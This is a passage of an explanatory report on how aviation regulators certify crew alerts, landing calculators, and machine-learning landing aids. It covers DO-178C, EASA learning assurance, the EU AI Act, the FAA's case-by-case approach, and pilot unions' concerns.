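For the overrun alert, this means showing which runway and surface condition the system is using. If a pilot selects "dry" on a wet runway, the other pilot should be able to see the mistake and correct it. Manufacturers usually test such features with pilots in mock-ups, simulators and aircraft. The requirement on errors excludes mistakes in manual flying skill, so it would not cover a pilot using too little rudder, as happened at Leeds.

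Section 25.1322 governs alerts. It sorts them by how quickly the crew must respond, and the examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Level | Response needed | Colour | Example during an approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediate awareness and immediate action | Red | Close to the ground, the aircraft will not stop on the runway |
| Caution | Immediate awareness, action afterwards | Amber or yellow | A new wind puts the crosswind above the limit during descent |
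| Advisory | Awareness, perhaps action later | Any except red or green | The overrun alert stops working during the cruise |

Warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing. The rule also restricts using red, amber and yellow for anything other than alerts. An applicant seeking certification for a display that marks acceptable braking in red, as the experimental diversion assistant did, would have to justify that choice.

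Designers must also limit false alerts, which come from a fault such as a bad sensor, and nuisance alerts, which occur when the system works as designed but no alert is needed. The rule sets no maximum rate for either. Even an accurate system can produce mostly unnecessary alerts when the danger is rare, so reviewers need to consider both how accurate the system is and how rare the danger is.

These rules apply most fully to new designs. Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a derivative of an older aircraft, so it did not have to meet all of the current alerting rule.

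### What software approval proves

Engineers can test a simple device in every possible state. For a complex system, the FAA accepts that such testing may be impossible, so it looks at how carefully the manufacturer developed the system. The industry standard ARP4754 covers the development of the whole system, and DO-178C covers the software.

DO-178C sets objectives for planning, writing, reviewing and testing the software. Level D has 26, Level C 62, Level B 69 and Level A 71. At higher levels, someone other than the developer must do more of the checking. Developers must trace every requirement to code and to a test, so that no function is left untested or added without a requirement.

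The levels also differ in how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. Suppose the overrun alert sounds only if the system is on, the aircraft is below 400 feet, and the predicted stopping point is past the end of the runway. These three conditions have eight possible combinations.

- Level C requires the tests to run every instruction, which one test that triggers the alert may achieve.
- Level B also requires both outcomes, alert and no alert, which takes at least two tests.
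- Level A requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least four.

Level B approval is good evidence that a program meets its requirements, but it does not provide a failure rate. Software does not wear out, and a mistake in a program produces the same wrong answer whenever the same circumstances recur. A manufacturer therefore cannot claim that Level B software fails less than once in 10 million hours just because that is the target for a hazardous failure.

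Compliance with DO-178C also does not prove that the requirements were right. If the requirements for Southwest's calculator called for capping the tailwind at the airline's limit, the program would have passed a test against them. An aid that ignores gusts could also pass if its requirements didn't mention them.

ARP4754 is meant to catch such mistakes by having engineers check that the requirements are complete and correct, but it doesn't always work. CATA reports that some manufacturers had not recorded operational requirements such as runway width at the level of the whole aircraft, so they did not reassess them when they changed the design.

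### The lighter route for a tablet

An electronic flight bag is a device, now usually a tablet, that replaces the charts, manuals and tables crews once carried on paper. Normally the airline gets the device approved as part of its operations, rather than the manufacturer getting it approved as part of the aircraft. The FAA's *Authorization for Use of Electronic Flight Bags* (2024) covers airlines and other commercial operators that want to replace required paper or use certain other applications. The FAA expects the replacement to be as accessible, usable and reliable as the paper.

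US and European guidance classify applications by how their failure would affect safety. Failure of a type A application has no effect, and failure of a type B application, such as a landing calculator, has a minor effect at most. An application whose failure could have a worse effect is not eligible for this route.

A "minor" rating is lenient for a wrong landing distance. If an installed system caused an overrun at 50 knots, the authorities would classify the failure as at least hazardous. The lower rating makes sense only if the crew or some other check catches the error, and that same assumption proved wrong on the 737 MAX. The guidance treats the calculator mainly as a replacement for a printed table, which can also be wrong or misread.

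Under the European guidance, the application should use the aircraft's published performance data and may estimate between published values but not beyond them. It has to pass tests that compare its results with those data across the conditions in which crews will use it. Testers also check the screens for features that invite mistakes and confirm that the same inputs always produce the same result. The airline has to control updates, train its crews and provide a backup in case the tablet fails.

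Both pilots should also do the calculation independently and compare results before using them. This should catch most entry mistakes, but not a wrong runway report that both pilots enter correctly. It also won't catch an error in the program, because both tablets run the same software.

These checks are reasonable for arithmetic based on approved tables, but they don't show that crews will understand the result. An application could pass them all and still display a stopping margin that a crew takes as permission to land in a crosswind above the limit. The airline can reduce that risk by displaying the crosswind limit next to the margin, or by hiding the margin when the crosswind exceeds the limit, as Southwest did for tailwind after the Midway accident.

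### A chatbot on the same tablet

A general-purpose chatbot could not qualify as a landing calculator by these standards. It answers from patterns in its training text instead of the aircraft's approved data, and nothing stops it from producing a figure outside the published range. It may also answer the same question differently at different times, and the models in AeroCopilotBench were similarly inconsistent. An airline would also struggle to control versions if the supplier could change the model without notice, since any change could invalidate the tests.

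Using a chatbot to search the manuals is a more realistic proposal. If the tool takes the pilot to the original page, the airline could argue that a failed search has no safety effect, because the crew can still open the manual and find the page. But if it displays "the limit is 33 knots" and the crew relies on that sentence, a wrong answer can contribute to an accident, and the application no longer belongs in type A.

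A third design would let a pilot type a question in ordinary language and have the model pass it to an approved calculator. The calculation would be as reliable as before, but the model could send the wrong inputs, such as a dry runway instead of a wet one. The airline would have to test the model's handling of inputs separately, and the pilots would need to see and confirm every input before the calculator ran.

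## How machine-learning aids are being approved

Testers can check a conventional landing calculator against the manufacturer's published data because engineers wrote its equations and know what answer each one should give. A machine-learning aid derives its calculation from examples, so reviewers need other evidence that it works. European and US regulators broadly agree on what that evidence should show. As of October 2026, however, the European rules and the industry standard meant to support them are still drafts, and neither regulator appears to have approved a machine-learning system that recommends landings.

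### Why nobody can trace a trained model line by line

DO-178C requires developers to trace each requirement to code and to a test. If a fixed-rule program has to count gusts, a reviewer can find the line that counts them and test it with a gusty wind.

A neural network, a common type of machine-learning model, has no such line. It consists of many small units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results:

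**unit's output = f(weight₁ × input₁ + weight₂ × input₂ + … + constant)**

The function f is simple and fixed. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the network's answers fit the examples. A small network with 20 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output has 12,301 weights and constants. No single one of them represents a rule about gusts, and if the network allows for gusts at all, it does so through thousands of them together.

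The usual measures of test coverage also fail for neural networks. At software level C, the tests must run every instruction. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input to a neural network exercises all its units to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. A trained model responds consistently to similar inputs rather than randomly, they add, but nobody wrote down what each response should be.

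EASA calls its approach learning assurance. The developer must show that it has found and corrected errors in the training process, that the model performs as required, and that the model also works on inputs that were not in its training data. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and up through testing. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes the diagram a W.

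### Defining the conditions and collecting the data

Suppose a manufacturer trains a neural network on 200,000 recorded landings of one airliner type. The network predicts how far the aircraft will stray from the centreline, based on crosswind, headwind, runway condition and width, and landing weight. It recommends landing if the prediction is below 8 metres. The operator's crosswind limit is 33 knots including gusts. This aid and all the figures are invented.

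The manufacturer first defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the aid is meant to work. These might be dry and wet runways at least 45 metres wide, crosswinds up to 33 knots in gusts, and an aircraft with no failures. An aircraft with a hydraulic failure would be outside the domain, even though its crew might want advice more than most crews do.

EASA's guidance also calls for documented datasets that suit the intended conditions and have no critical gaps or biases. Landing records have both, and the gaps are worst near the crosswind limit. Suppose the manufacturer divides each of the five inputs into five bands, and only 400 of the 200,000 landings fall in the strongest crosswind band, 28 to 33 knots. The other four inputs can combine in 625 ways within that band, so at least 225 combinations would have no landings.

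The 400 landings are also an unrepresentative sample. Crews that went around left no record of what would have happened if they had landed. Many airlines set lower crosswind limits for inexperienced pilots, so mostly experienced pilots would have flown the landings near 33 knots. The aid could therefore underestimate the risk for a new first officer. Simulated landings could fill some of the gaps, but van Es's doubts about how simulators model tyre grip would also apply to that training data.

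### Testing the trained model

The manufacturer then tests the model on landings that it kept out of the training data. An average score is nearly useless because so few of these landings are near the limit. If the aid were wrong on a quarter of the 400 landings near the limit and right on all the others, it would still be right 99.95% of the time. The manufacturer has to report performance near the limit separately, and count wrong recommendations to land separately from needless warnings.

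Generalisation means performing well on landings the model has not seen:

**generalisation gap = error rate on new landings − error rate on training landings**

In its guidance, EASA asks for a numerical bound on how well the model generalises. If the manufacturer reserves a fifth of its data for testing, it has about 80 landings near the limit. Two errors among them give an error rate of 2.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be nearly 8%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the manufacturer would need about 300 such landings without an error. About two landings in a thousand are near the limit, so the test set would need about 150,000 landings. Even then, the result would hold only for pilots, airports and weather like those in the test.

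The EU's Horizon Europe programme funded research on how to do this in practice, and EASA managed it. The two-year MLEAP project looked for ways to measure how well a model generalises, how complete the data is and how robust the model is. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, which announces the final report, lists Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis as partners.

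Robustness means that a small change in the input does not cause a large change in the output. In the earlier example, rounding the reported wind direction alone meant the crosswind in gusts could be anywhere from 30 to 34 knots. Testers could run the model across that range and check that the prediction changes smoothly. A cautious design would use the worst prediction in that range rather than the one for the reported direction.

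Gusts outside the training range are more dangerous. Suppose the recorded aircraft strayed 3 metres in a 20-knot crosswind and 4 metres in a 30-knot one. A model that continued this line would predict 5.5 metres at 45 knots and recommend landing, although the pilot might run out of rudder at that speed, a limit the training data would not show. The system therefore needs a separate monitor that compares each input with the domain and withholds the recommendation if the input is outside it. The display should state the reason, because a crew might take a blank screen to mean that there is no problem.

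Finally, the manufacturer has to test the version that will fly. Developers train models on powerful computers, and converting a model to run on a smaller aircraft processor can change its outputs slightly. EASA's guidance requires evidence that the conversion does not degrade the model. EASA also initially accepts only offline supervised learning, meaning the model learns from examples with known outcomes and does not change in flight.

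### Explaining the advice and monitoring it in service

EASA distinguishes explanations for engineers from explanations for crews. Engineers need to find out why a model gave a wrong answer. A crew needs enough information, at the right time, to decide whether to rely on the advice.

For the landing aid, "predicted deviation 6 metres" would be a poor explanation, because a pilot can't check it. A more useful explanation would show the wind, runway condition and limit the aid used, along with the number of similar landings in its training data. A pilot who saw that a recommendation was based on only three similar landings would have good reason to ignore it. A fluent explanation that the crew can't check may only make the crew rely more on the aid.

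The manufacturer would still have work to do after approval. EASA's guidance calls for recorded data so that the manufacturer can monitor safety in service and investigators can reconstruct an accident. The manufacturer also has to watch for drift, in which conditions gradually or suddenly stop matching the training data. For example, a model trained on runway reports from before November 2021 would have learned from older report formats. Moving an airport's anemometer could cause a similar problem.

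Using the aid would also distort the evidence of its accuracy. If crews land when the aid displays "land" and go around otherwise, the airline will never find out whether the rejected landings would have been safe. Wrong recommendations to land would show up in the records, but only after the aircraft had strayed.

### A fixed-rule check on the learned model

The manufacturer could add a small conventional program that calculates the crosswind and blocks any recommendation to land when it exceeds the limit. Engineers can trace and test this program in the usual way. It should read the wind report directly and hold its own copy of the limits, since an error in shared inputs or shared code could make both the program and the machine-learning aid fail. It should not be able to recommend a landing itself.

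This is a simple form of run-time assurance, in which a trusted program supervises one that is harder to verify. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report in the US transportation department's library, assesses this technique and other ways to reduce the risk, but concludes that aviation still needs new AI-specific standards.

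The check reliably stops only one kind of error. In each case below, the learned model recommends landing and the wet-runway limit is 33 knots.

| Situation | Fixed-rule check | What reaches the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crosswind is 36 kt | Blocks the advice | "Above limit" |
| Reported crosswind is 30 kt, but the true value is 37 | Passes it | Wrong advice |
| Report says "wet", but slush covers the runway | Applies the wet limit and passes it | Wrong advice |
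| Crosswind is 30 kt, but the model underestimates the deviation | Passes it | Wrong advice |

The last three rows make approval difficult. A runway excursion at 30 to 60 knots is at least hazardous, and software that could cause one normally has to meet level B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not initially accept machine learning at levels A or B. In conventional design, an independent safeguard can sometimes justify a lower level for the part it protects. But EASA does not allow a lower level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system, and this safeguard would miss too many errors to justify one by itself. The manufacturer would also have to show that crews catch the remaining errors, which was the weak point in the assessment of the 737 MAX.

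### Where a landing recommender fits in EASA's AI levels

EASA also sorts AI systems into levels by how they divide work with people. These levels are separate from software levels A to E, which depend on how much harm a failure could cause. The landing examples are illustrations.

| AI level | Division of work | Example during an approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Helps people take in and analyse information | Estimates the gusts near the runway |
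| 1B, cognitive assistance | Helps people decide and choose an action | Recommends landing or a diversion |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out agreed tasks towards the crew's goal | Enters and flies the diversion the crew has chosen |
| 2B, collaboration | Works towards a shared goal and can adjust who does what | Replans the approach with the crew as the wind changes |
| 3, advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Chooses a runway and lands |

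A landing recommender belongs at Level 1B because it proposes an action and leaves the crew to carry it out. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for automation that processes information without interacting directly with users or affecting a decision.

The boundary between Levels 1A and 1B depends on wording as well as function. A display that marks a runway in green formally presents information, but the diversion experiment suggests that some crews may read it as permission to land. A manufacturer that claims Level 1A for such a display should have to show that crews do not use it as a recommendation.

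### Overreliance, human oversight and override

EASA warns in its paper that users may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The human role has to be workable, with suitable training, alerts, clear responsibility, and ways to override the system and recover from a failure. EASA once treated overreliance mainly as an ethical question, but slides by Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show the issue moving to the human-factors objectives, where it fits better because human-factors specialists can test it.

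Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out the human oversight requirement that EASA has to reflect. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system.

A Level 1B landing aid would easily meet the override requirement, since the crew can ignore its advice. At Level 2A, the crew would need a quick way to cancel a diversion that the system had already entered. Being able to override the system doesn't guarantee that a crew will notice when they should. The students in Skitka's study could override every wrong instruction but still followed many of them.

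A more convincing test would be to give crews wrong landing advice in a simulator and measure how often they follow it. This could help answer a question raised in EASA's paper, whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. The paper sets no maximum for how often crews may accept wrong advice.

### What is in force in Europe

None of EASA's proposed AI rules is in force yet. EASA published its first guidance for Level 1 in 2021 and Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, which covers Levels 1 and 2, in March 2024. EASA writes in the foreword to Issue 02 that it is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. A manufacturer can still use it, because EASA can turn its objectives into conditions for a particular project. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by this route at the end of 2025, but EASA's paper of September 2026 mentions none.

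| Text | What it covers | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for Levels 1 and 2 | Published 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026; EASA's replies pending on 10 September |
| Second proposal | Applies those requirements to areas such as airworthiness and air operations | Planned for 2026; apparently not yet published |
| Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Published 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August |

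A notice of proposed amendment (NPA) is a draft on which EASA invites comments. This one covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that learn from data, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). The status of the comments comes from Ryan's report from EASA's September conference. Landing aids depend heavily on the second proposal. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, lists the regulations on initial airworthiness, air operations and aircrew among those EASA intends to amend.

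Issue 03 is also only a proposal. EASA (2026) describes it as the last Concept Paper planned under its current roadmap. The announcement does not mention language models, which EASA classes as hybrid AI in its roadmap. The September conference programme included them, but mainly as a research subject. A company seeking approval for a language model that advises on landings therefore has much less guidance than one seeking approval for a small network trained on recorded landings.

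### How the AI Act reaches aircraft

The AI Act mostly leaves aviation to aviation law. Section B of its Annex I lists laws for which Article 2(2) switches off most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems. What remains is mainly the rule for classifying such systems, the articles that amend other laws, and a review clause. The EU's basic aviation regulation is on this list, so EASA's approval process does not gain a separate AI Act assessment beside it. (As adopted in 2024, the entry refers only to unmanned aircraft, so it is debatable whether Article 2(2) covers airliners at all. Either way, the high-risk requirements are meant to reach them through aviation rules.)

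Article 108 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 when it makes certain aviation rules about AI safety components. These requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. "Take into account" leaves room to adapt them, and EASA attempts this in NPA 2025-07.

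In July 2026, an amending law added the duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation while leaving aviation's existing authorities in charge, according to an online commentary, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. Although described in the law as a technical correction, the change is relevant to landing aids because two of the seven articles concern air operations, the area of law under which airlines get approval for tablet applications. The earlier version covered airworthiness, and so mainly equipment built into the aircraft.

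### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has not proposed a comparable set of rules. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the agency favours working within existing certification processes, starting with low-risk uses and learning from real projects. It separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in operation, and considers only learned systems for initial approvals. Its principles also include not personifying AI, so that responsibility stays with the people who design the system.

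An early test case was Collins Aerospace's software for recommending a cruising altitude, which uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is at level D. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed with the company on how it could show compliance.

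This precedent helps a landing recommender less than it might seem. A poor cruising altitude usually wastes fuel, while a poor landing recommendation can put an aircraft off the runway. Collins could also presumably run the original algorithm for all the correct answers it needed for training and testing. No algorithm gives the correct answer for a gusty landing on a wet runway, so a landing aid's developer would have to rely on records and simulations.

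The FAA also puts more emphasis than EASA on the finished model. In meetings with industry, it has listed the properties that a manufacturer should measure:

- how precisely the model reproduces the expected outputs
- how it behaves inside and outside its domain
- how large its errors are likely to be
- how much confidence the statistics support
- how sensitive it is to small changes in the input
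- how completely the data cover the domain

EASA's guidance calls for much of the same evidence as the FAA's list, so the two differ mainly in emphasis. But the FAA's list makes it harder to overlook that a well-run training process can still produce a bad model.

The FAA does not appear to have replaced the roadmap with a newer policy on machine learning in aircraft. Its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026. The agency continues to fund research, including work by Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE on an alternative way to argue that an AI-based system is safe.

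### The unfinished industry standard

Regulators in Europe and the United States both accept the software standard DO-178C, so a manufacturer can develop software once for both. Industry hopes for the same from a machine-learning standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has been working on machine-learning standards since 2019.

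The standard is late. Its first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. EASA had worried that the standard might not be ready in time to support the new rules, and the FAA thought it focused too much on the development process.

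The first edition would cover only fixed models trained by supervised learning, up to level C. It leaves out human factors, which the committee is treating in a separate report, also still a draft. A manufacturer could therefore follow the whole standard without testing whether pilots over-rely on its landing aid. EASA's human-factors objectives would have to cover over-reliance instead.

### Objections from industry and pilots

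Manufacturers worry mostly about cost and duplication. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, argue that without a common process companies would have to certify the same system twice, which could make machine learning too expensive to use. They have a commercial interest, but their concern is reasonable because Issue 02 alone runs to 283 pages and the FAA may want different evidence.

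Some in industry question whether machine learning needs special treatment. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes one participant, Ford, who says that engineers should verify how a function behaves and affects safety, whatever technique it uses. This approach works well if they can test the behaviour thoroughly, but it fails for the landing aid because the cases that matter most have the least data. FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page on its machine-learning work, states that safety assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

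EASA has responded to the complaint about burden by saying that the effort should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system, so a low-risk aid would need less evidence. The two agencies have also promised to make full use of their existing agreement on accepting each other's findings. Neither reply guarantees that one set of evidence will satisfy both agencies.

Pilots' unions object to the possibility that airlines will use AI to justify smaller crews. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that union leaders planned to fight what they called a profit-driven push for such crews by some manufacturers and airlines. Airbus and Cathay Pacific had studied more automation on the A350 that might let one pilot rest while the other flew alone. In a joint position paper, *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), the European and international pilots'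 associations accept that AI can improve decisions but insist that it must support pilots rather than replace them.

EASA describes its approach as human-centred, and NPA 2025-07 stops at Level 2, where people still oversee the system. EASA also commissioned a study of reduced crews, led by NLR. In Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the European Cockpit Association takes the study's final report as a clear sign that single-pilot operation is not ready. However, Issue 03 explores operations in which the human user may be remote or absent, so the unions have some reason to keep following EASA's work.

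Approving a landing aid would not by itself permit an airline to remove a pilot, and the aid's safety case would probably assume that the pilot monitoring independently works out the crosswind and looks up the limit. If that pilot were resting or no longer on board, nobody would make that check, and the manufacturer would have to reassess the aid for a single pilot.
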